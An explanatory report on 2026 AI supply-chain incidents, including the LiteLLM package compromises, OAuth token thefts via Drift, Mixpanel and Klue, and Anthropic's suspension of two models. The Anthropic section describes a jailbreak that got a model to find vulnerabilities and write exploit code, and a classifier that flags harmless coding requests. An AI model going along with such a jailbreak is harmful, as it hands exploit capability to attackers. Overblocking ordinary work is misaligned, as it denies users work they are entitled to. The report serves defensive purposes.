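LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies three groups that were exposed. The main group had run the install command that day without pinning a version. Others had built their own Docker image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in the same way. The third group may never have heard of LiteLLM, because they had installed other software, such as a toolkit for building agents, that fetched it as a dependency.

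Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies. Customers of the hosted service, people who installed from the public source code, and anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also safe.

### How long the packages were live, and how many organisations they hit

LiteLLM says the March packages were live for about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, written the same day, gives at least two hours. The 40 minutes end at PyPI's quarantine of the packages, which CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts at about 11:25 UTC. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, so counting to the deletion gives more than five hours.

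Forty minutes is the best estimate of how long new installations could download the packages from PyPI, because quarantine stops downloads. But a company with its own package cache may keep distributing a copy after that. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00.

The number of victims became clearer only in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 organisations. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports "more than 2,500" affected organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines.

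The first three figures roughly agree, though one company can own several domains. The figure for pipelines is harder to accept because Sonatype reported three million downloads of LiteLLM a day, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes across all versions. The estimate may count separate runs of the same pipeline, or include data that TeamPCP stole elsewhere. All these figures describe organisations whose credentials may have leaked, and many may have replaced the credentials before anyone used them.

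### October: a key that nobody cancelled

On 27 May LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It contained the master key to the company's own installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, and overwriting the file did not remove any copies that others had already made.

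An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. GitHub didn't require a second proof of identity, because it treats such a token as having already passed that check.

That evening the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's private repositories that sent out two more engineers' tokens. The job records disappeared minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

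On 21 October the attacker proposed a change to where the release pipeline got its source code. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. The pipeline then took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably made the attack harder to notice but was not necessary for it.

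| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear, under general labels such as "latest" as well as the version number |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
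| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it, at about 6 a.m. their time |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

In October, the compromised images stayed up 50 minutes longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. In March, the official image had been a safe way to install LiteLLM. Only business customers who used LiteLLM's private image registry escaped both attacks regardless of which version they requested.

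Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package from PyPI using ClickPy, a public record of downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The number of victims is unclear from this count because one pipeline can download a package many times a day, and security companies download packages to examine them. The count also excludes the Docker images. LiteLLM's usual 92 million downloads a month would come to about 220,000 over the same period, so most installations seem to have requested an older version.

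The malware ran whenever Python started, like the second March package. It looked for much the same credentials, as well as logins for AI coding tools, and tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database. About four and a half hours later, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Australian police had charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign, but nobody had identified the October attacker.

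### The market for stolen AI access

The checks on Amazon's models fit LLMjacking, a crime in which thieves run AI models at someone else's expense or sell the access. Researchers at Google and its incident response firm Mandiant found that it cost some companies more than $100,000 in a day. The bill reached $1 million in some attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

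One group often steals the access and another resells it. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers think it can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim owing nearly $1 million.

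Thieves do not always use stolen keys heavily at once. Between early October and early November 2026, 14 platforms on which programmers build and host AI applications reported break-ins, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no single flaw or group behind all the break-ins, but it tracked the use of keys stolen from two companies. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 arrived in 30 hours. The other went unused for a week, then received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

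An organisation that checks its bill two days after a theft may therefore see nothing wrong. Alerts can also miss the tests, because some thieves keep their test requests too small to trigger them. A hard spending limit at the provider works better here than an alert, though a busy customer can also hit it.

### What the repairs after March missed

LiteLLM had improved its pipeline after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists releases through a private repository, signed Docker images, short-lived permission to publish on PyPI, and an approval account tied to a device in the office. These measures deal with the March problem, where a bad component in the pipeline could read credentials meant for other steps.

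They did not cover an attacker with the owner's powers, who could rewrite the pipeline's instructions. The attacker gained that access through an experimental tool outside the release process, using a key that the company already knew it had exposed. Jensen and Wang present the attack mainly as a lesson in replacing such keys. The owner's token seems just as important, because a leaked master key would have done much less damage if the platform behind it had held a token with few permissions.

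After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it could trust. It began cancelling every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken. According to LiteLLM, it replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to "keyless" signing, which uses no stored key, from 15 November. With keyless signing, a service checks the pipeline's identity each time and issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have prevented the October release, because the hijacked pipeline could have obtained a certificate in the same way.

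### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table gives the effect of six common safeguards on the two attacks. All but the fifth are things a customer does.

| Safeguard | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the signature | No, because LiteLLM began signing its Docker images only afterwards | No, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the release |
| Checking the provenance record | Perhaps, if earlier releases had carried one and its absence had raised an alarm | Only by comparing the exact name of the source repository |
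| Pinning the exact version | Yes, if the pin covered indirect dependencies | Yes, but not for an image labelled "latest" |
| Waiting a day before updating | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived credentials at LiteLLM | Probably, as the stolen publishing credentials would have expired | Probably, if the master key had expired within four months |
| Keeping a list of components | No, but it would have shown who had the package | No, but it would have shown who had the package |

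Python's installer compares hashes, but this did not help in March. The attackers published with genuine credentials, so the hashes matched the malicious files, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. The malicious code was in neither the March source nor the official source for 1.107.0, so comparing the packages with the public source code would have exposed both releases, but few customers have time to do this.

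A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and automated process produced a file, but it does not show that the process itself was secure. In May 2026, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. These included packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and from the French AI company Mistral. The malicious TanStack and Mistral packages had valid provenance records. The attack did not affect LiteLLM because it calls Mistral's API directly and does not install Mistral's package.

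The October build record for LiteLLM's Docker image was more useful, because it listed the false repository with the hyphen as the source. Software that checked only whether the record was valid would have accepted it, but a rule requiring the source to be exactly "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected it. The owner's token would also have let the attacker put the malicious code in the real repository, and the image would then have passed even that rule.

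Pinning a dependency protects a project only if nobody can change what the pin refers to. Projects that had pinned Trivy to a version tag still ran the malicious code in March, because TeamPCP had changed what the tags pointed to. Nobody can redirect a hash this way, so pinning to a hash is safer.

Pinning also keeps out fixes, which is the usual argument against it and a serious one for LiteLLM. Shriki's team found a flaw that let an outsider open a session with a made-up token, and one that let a logged-in user take over the server. Google's researchers saw an attacker exploit another flaw in a LiteLLM gateway. An organisation that pinned LiteLLM in March and never updated it would have avoided the October malware but kept the flaws.

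A short delay before installing new releases is a reasonable compromise. PyPI quarantined both sets of packages in under two hours, and TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, so a one-day wait would have been enough. These companies' scanners do not depend on customers installing the package first, so they could still find malware if everyone waited. The delay would not help against malicious code that stayed hidden for a month. Staff also need a way to skip it when a fix is urgent.

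Making credentials short-lived limits how long a thief can use the ones that malware steals. A one-hour cloud credential would have expired before the tests that Wiz saw in October, but not before the 30-minute tests on the hosting platforms. Malware that is still running can also steal the next credential, so the machine has to be clean as well.

### Which keys to replace, and in what order

Suppose the furniture shop's gateway restarted at 12:30 UTC on 21 October and fetched the image labelled "latest". The staff first have to find out whether any other systems were affected. They search build logs, lists of installed packages and stored Docker images for version 1.107.0, and also check programs that use LiteLLM indirectly. A temporary machine that ran this version for ten minutes before it was deleted counts as affected, because the malware could have sent off the machine's keys in that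 time.

Organisations should not start Python on a suspect machine, even to check which version of LiteLLM it has, because that runs the malware again. They can look for the malicious files with other tools, but finding none does not prove that the machine is clean. It is safer to disconnect the machine, keep a copy for investigation and build a new one from a clean version. Upgrading LiteLLM alone is not enough, because the thief would still have the keys.

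The next step is to list what any program on that machine could read, which is usually more than LiteLLM itself used. For the shop's gateway, the list covers the keys for the language model and the embedding model, the gateway's master key and database password, and the server's own cloud credentials. Logs can hold keys too. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could write customers' API keys into its logs in plain text. On a programmer's laptop, the list would also include saved browser logins and GitHub tokens.

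The shop can then use a clean machine to replace the credentials, starting with those that would let an attacker undo the rest of the work.

1. Credentials that can create other credentials or change security settings, such as cloud administrator accounts, GitHub owner tokens and the gateway's master key. Staff should also end all open sessions, since a stolen session can work without a password.
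2. Credentials that publish the shop's own software or update its website, because an attacker could use them to infect its customers, as happened to LiteLLM in March.
3. Keys for AI providers, which thieves can sell quickly. A low spending limit gives some protection until the staff get to them.
4. Passwords for the order system and other databases. A clinic or a law firm might reasonably move these above the AI keys, because a provider may refund a bill but nobody can take back a leaked medical record.
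5. The remaining credentials on the list, including personal logins and the keys that the gateway issued to the shop's applications.

Credentials in the first group are worth cancelling before their replacements are ready. The chat assistant may stop working for an hour, but that will probably do less harm than leaving a thief with administrator access. For the others, staff can issue the new credential, switch the application to it and immediately cancel the old one.

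Someone has to try each old key and confirm that the system refuses it. LiteLLM's staff knew in May which keys needed cancelling, but one stayed valid. A table with a column for "old key refused" and a name beside each entry would probably have caught it.

Replacing stolen keys does not remove anything the thief has already set up. Google's researchers found accounts that attackers had created to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Staff should therefore review every account and key created since the malware first ran, and watch spending for several weeks.

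## Data lost through a connected AI service

The LiteLLM attacks reached organisations through software they had installed. An organisation that has installed nothing can also lose data if somebody breaks into an outside service that has access to its systems. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat service owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many had also connected it to Salesforce, an online database where they kept sales contacts and customers' support requests.

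### How a standing access token works

Drift needed to reach a customer's Salesforce records even when no one was signed in. OAuth, a common standard for connecting online services, allows this without the customer sharing a password. An administrator at the customer clicks "connect" in Drift, signs in to Salesforce and approves a list of permissions. Salesforce then gives Drift two strings of characters, called the access token and the refresh token. Drift sends the access token with every request. When it expires, usually within hours, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one. The refresh token may last until someone cancels it.

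One approval can therefore stay in force for years. The administrator may have given a password and a second proof of identity at the start, but the service never has to provide them again. In the ordinary form of OAuth, anyone who presents a valid access token gets in. As Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*, this is why stolen tokens let the Drift attackers avoid multi-factor login completely.

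### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

According to Mandiant's findings, published on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the tokens for customers' connections. As of September, according to CyberScoop, Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers first got into GitHub. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept the secrets for its cloud systems in GitHub, so access to GitHub also gave the attackers access to the cloud systems.

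From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes ordinary database queries for accounts, users, sales and support cases. The attackers then searched the results for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Their requests carried genuine tokens, so in most cases the attackers did not have to pass the customers' login checks. They also did not need to manipulate Drift's chat model or find a flaw in Salesforce.

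Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft first said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, using tokens from the Drift Email feature. Google also told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

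Google analyst Austin Larsen gave the company's count of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce said a "small number" of customers were affected, which may be fair as a share of all its customers. Several later accounts, including Konthalapally's, drop the word "potentially" and say that the attackers compromised more than 700 organisations. That claim is too strong, because at least one company the attackers targeted lost nothing.

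### What happened at Cloudflare, Zscaler and Okta

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Two days later they spent hours counting records and working out how much they could request within Salesforce's limits. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job that had copied it, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from other logs.

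Nobody told Cloudflare about the theft until 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens. The attackers had not taken attachments, but some of the stolen messages contained keys that customers had pasted in. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. On 2 September, 16 days after the theft, it wrote to the affected customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

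Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Its security chief, Sam Curry, explained in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that it planned to retire its Drift token by the end of August, deliberately waiting to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attackers used the token before then. *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025), the company's own statement, lists customers' names, business contact details, licensing information and text from some support cases among the data they reached. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce warned it, but the warning came a week after the thefts had ended. The company says it has found no misuse of the data.

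Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also used Drift but lost no data. It had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a known range of internet addresses. The attackers tried the stolen token from an address outside that range, and Salesforce refused it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta has an obvious interest in telling this story, but Zscaler, which did lose data, drew the same lesson.

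Few companies restrict addresses in this way because the work is slow and every supplier has to list the addresses it uses. The restriction also wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from Drift's own servers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends cryptographically binding each token to the program that received it, so that a copied token won't work on another machine. Customers can do this only if the services on both sides support it.

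### Mixpanel

In November 2025, an attacker breached Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's suppliers. Mixpanel measures how people use websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where customers manage their API accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a phishing campaign by text message on 8 November. The attacker got into part of its systems and exported a dataset that included details of OpenAI's users.

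OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, operating systems and browsers, the websites users had come from, and user and organisation IDs. The dataset held no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, so OpenAI did not advise customers to replace their keys. The danger was that a criminal could use the list to find out who manages an organisation's OpenAI account and send that person a convincing fake message about an urgent problem with it.

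Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the attack, and OpenAI told its users the next day. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers, but this could not recover the stolen data. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel a random number in place of each name and email address, it would probably have received much the same statistics, and the thief would have got far less.

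### Suppliers of suppliers

Mixpanel supplied OpenAI, which made it an indirect supplier to OpenAI's customers. Drift was likewise an indirect supplier to the Cloudflare customers whose support messages leaked. Contracts often call an indirect supplier a subprocessor if it handles the customer's data. The customer usually has no contract with it and cannot cancel its access, and may learn its name only from a list that the direct supplier publishes.

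These lists change. Salesloft added Confluent's data-streaming service as a subprocessor for services including Drift in February 2026, followed by the chatbot company Ada in March and another company, 1Mind, in May. A customer that sent Salesloft its yearly security questionnaire in January would have had an outdated answer within weeks.

A questionnaire would probably not have revealed either weakness, even with an up-to-date list. Salesloft now advertises annual audits, outside penetration tests and a disaster recovery plan, but a company can have all of these and still leave a way into its cloud account in its code store. Questionnaires check whether a control exists, whereas the Drift attackers exploited a connection between two systems that Salesloft's staff may not have thought about. Curry says Salesloft passed Zscaler's questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

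Truthful answers from OpenAI about its own systems would not have revealed the weakness at Mixpanel, because the attacker never entered OpenAI's systems. At best, the answers would have included Mixpanel's name, but not whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent text message. Questions about the data itself are more useful: which outside companies receive it, which fields they get, where the supplier keeps the customer's tokens, and how soon the supplier must report a theft.

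### Klue and the attacks of 2026

In June 2026 the same thing happened at Klue, a Canadian service that collects information about competitors for sales teams. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other systems. According to a Russian account, Xakep's *Украденные токены и двойное вымогательство* (2026), CrowdStrike investigators traced the attack to a stolen GitHub token. On 11 June the attackers used that token to add code to the part of Klue that handled these connections, and the code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Klue had earlier blamed a credential created in 2022 for a pilot project and never revoked.

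*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the Klue breach had affected them. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names Huntress and Tanium among the victims. According to Cyber Daily, Tanium had already been a victim of the Drift breach, which came through a different supplier.

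The attackers used nearly the same method in both cases, going from GitHub to the supplier's store of tokens and then to customers' sales records. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes both attacks to one criminal group, but a gang called Icarus claimed the Klue attack and Google had not identified the Drift attackers. The thieves did different things with the data. Icarus demanded money from Klue and its customers. Another group then hacked Icarus and sent the victims its own demands, which makes paying for a promise of deletion look even less sensible.

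Attackers have also used connections that allow more than reading. In October 2026 they stole a credential that worked for every customer of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. It is not an AI service, but customers had given it standing access to Microsoft 365 in much the same way. The security company Huntress confirmed break-ins at 162 or more customer accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). In one of them, a ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and added credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Wiz has since seen the group pursue other software vendors to reach their customers' data.

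### Making the next loss smaller

A customer cannot prevent a breach at its supplier, but it can limit what the supplier's tokens give access to. The first step is to list all connected services. Purchase records are not enough, as a 2026 breach at the hosting company Vercel showed. Vercel was not a customer of the AI company Context.ai, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's office tool with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. An attacker who had stolen the tool's token took over the employee's Google account and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems, according to Vercel's statement, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*.

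Administrators can find these connections in the lists of approved applications that Google, Microsoft and Salesforce provide, and can require approval before staff add more. The furniture shop's inventory might look like this.

| Service | Connected to | What it can do | When the token expires | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Customer contacts and support messages | Read and change everything | Never | Allow it only to add a contact |
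| Delivery tracker | Order system | Read delivery addresses | After 30 days | Keep, and accept it only from the supplier's addresses |
| Survey tool, unused since spring | Customer email list | Read everything | Never | Disconnect today |
| Note-taking assistant that an employee added | Her work email and calendar | Everything her account can | Never | Disconnect, and offer an approved tool |

The third column usually needs the most attention. As with an agent, the safest permission is the smallest one that lets the service do its job. A chat service that passes on visitors' questions may not need to read years of support cases. Some services do need wide access, such as a backup program that must read the files it copies, so an organisation has to choose those suppliers and monitor their activity more carefully.

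Expiry dates work best for connections that an organisation has stopped using, such as Zscaler's. They are less reliable against a thief who is already at work. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers took about four and a half days from their first login to the export, so a weekly change would have had roughly a two in three chance of falling within that time. But the export took only minutes, and a thief who expected the change could have hurried. A thief still inside the supplier could also have taken the new token. The expiry date has to cover the refresh token too, because otherwise the thief can keep renewing the access token.

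The attackers could copy only what was still in the database. The stolen text contained 104 keys, although Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in support messages. Software can look for keys in incoming messages and blank them out, and an organisation can delete closed cases after a fixed period. Deleting cases means support staff will lose some history they occasionally need, so a shop might keep the record of a sofa's repair for the length of its guarantee and delete the conversation about it after a few months.

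Last, staff need to practise disconnecting outside services. Cloudflare disabled the Drift account, cancelled its secrets, removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions, then cut every other outside service off from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new secrets. This came too late to prevent the theft, but it closed routes the attackers might have used next. Elastic, a search software company, investigated even though it had received no notice that the breach had affected it, and found one exposed email account that it might otherwise have missed.

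A rehearsal would show who can cancel each connection. Salesloft cancelled the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected Drift with an ordinary API key had to cancel the key in the other service. A rehearsal would also show what stops working. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September 2025, so its chat window was missing from customers' websites. The shop could rehearse on a quiet morning by cancelling the chat service's token, then checking that the order system refuses the chat service's next request and that visitors can still find a telephone number.

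If the service could change settings as well as read data, disconnecting it is not enough. ConnectWise warned customers that shutting off its applications would not reverse changes already made through them, according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*. As they would after installing a malicious package, staff need to look for accounts and credentials the thief added and, in a mail system, for new rules that forward messages.

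## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An organisation can lose access to an AI service even when the provider has had no outage or security breach. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

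Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

### From launch to return

Most of the dates below come from two Anthropic posts. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) was published on the day of the order, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was published when the government lifted it. The time of the cut-off comes from Willison (2026), whose program was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening.

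| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the government's directive | Both models, for a few more hours |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's requests to Fable 5 start to fail | Anthropic's other models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Mythos 5 for those organisations, Fable 5 for nobody |
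| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | No change yet for Fable 5 |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 for direct customers, with cloud companies to follow |

Fable 5 was available for three days and then unavailable for more than 18 days. The partial return of Mythos 5 covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Partners outside the United States waited longer.

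### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. It says it had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A billing address does not reveal anyone's nationality, and an API key identifies only the company that holds it. If the furniture shop's assistant had run on Fable 5, neither the shop nor Anthropic would have known the nationality of the customers using it.

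CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown, so that was, strictly speaking, Anthropic's decision. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* calls the shutdown the only practical way to comply, because all customers share the same service. The approvals of 26 June suggest that access for named organisations was workable, but they came two weeks later and needed the government's agreement.

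American companies with only American staff lost the models too, so choosing a provider from their own country did not protect them.

### What customers experienced

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, but the API did not switch customers to it automatically. Willison's request failed with error code 404, which normally means that something does not exist, and a message to use Opus 4.8 instead. A program that retried after errors would have kept failing. Staff who knew where to find the model's name in their settings could have restored the service by changing it, but they would then have relied on a model they might never have tested for that job.

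The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that references to the suspended models could be in internal tools, sales platforms, agents or test systems, sometimes under an alias. A vendor might also keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it. The firm advised clients to record when access ended and which substitute they used, and to check their promises to customers and their data-handling rules before sending the work to another model.

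It also warned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. An assistant set to follow the latest release could have moved to Fable 5 during the week and lost access to it on the Friday, while one pinned to Opus 4.8 would have kept working.

Customers who bought the model through a cloud company had evidently lost access too, and they had to wait longer to get it back. When Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services on 1 July, it said it would re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

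There is little documented evidence of serious losses, most likely because three days is too short for most organisations to come to depend on a new model. The Next Web reported that businesses which had built around the models had no timetable for their return, but it did not name any of these businesses. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is probably the number who could have used Fable 5, and far fewer will have relied on it. The same order would have done much more damage six months after the launch.

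The restored service was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour that worried the government, and acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A company that used Fable 5 to check its code therefore had reason to repeat its tests of the model in July, even though the model's name was the same.

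### The government's concern

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5.

News reports give some of the reasoning. Bove writes that the administration feared hostile actors could use such a method to bypass protections against malicious use. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions concern about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies, and reports that the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

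Anthropic's own statements give the concern some basis. The company claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, a method that removed those safeguards completely would give similar abilities to anyone with an account. The dispute was about whether the reported method came close to doing that.

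Accounts of what prompted the order differ. The Next Web pointed to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and followed two weeks of talks with the government and Amazon, but the post on X may have added to the concern.

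### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. On 12 June the company said that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The post of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every model it tested could do the same, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the new classifier blocked the method more than 99% of the time.

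The company also objected to the procedure. It said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no leading developer could release anything, because nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

Much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. The company chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests, and is the source for the statement that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Without the Amazon report and the Commerce Department's letter, outsiders cannot tell whether the government knew of something more serious. The dates, the scope of the order and the shutdown are much better established, because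 officials, news agencies and customers independently confirmed parts of them.

### The terms of the return, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Customers who returned to Fable 5 in July were therefore using a model that the government had said it might restrict again. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

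OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." No customer lost a model already in use, but organisations that had planned projects around the launch had to wait. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, so a provider's announced launch date may now also depend on officials.

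### The Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label

Three months before the June order, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, acted against Anthropic over the terms for using Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. More than an hour before the deadline,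 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

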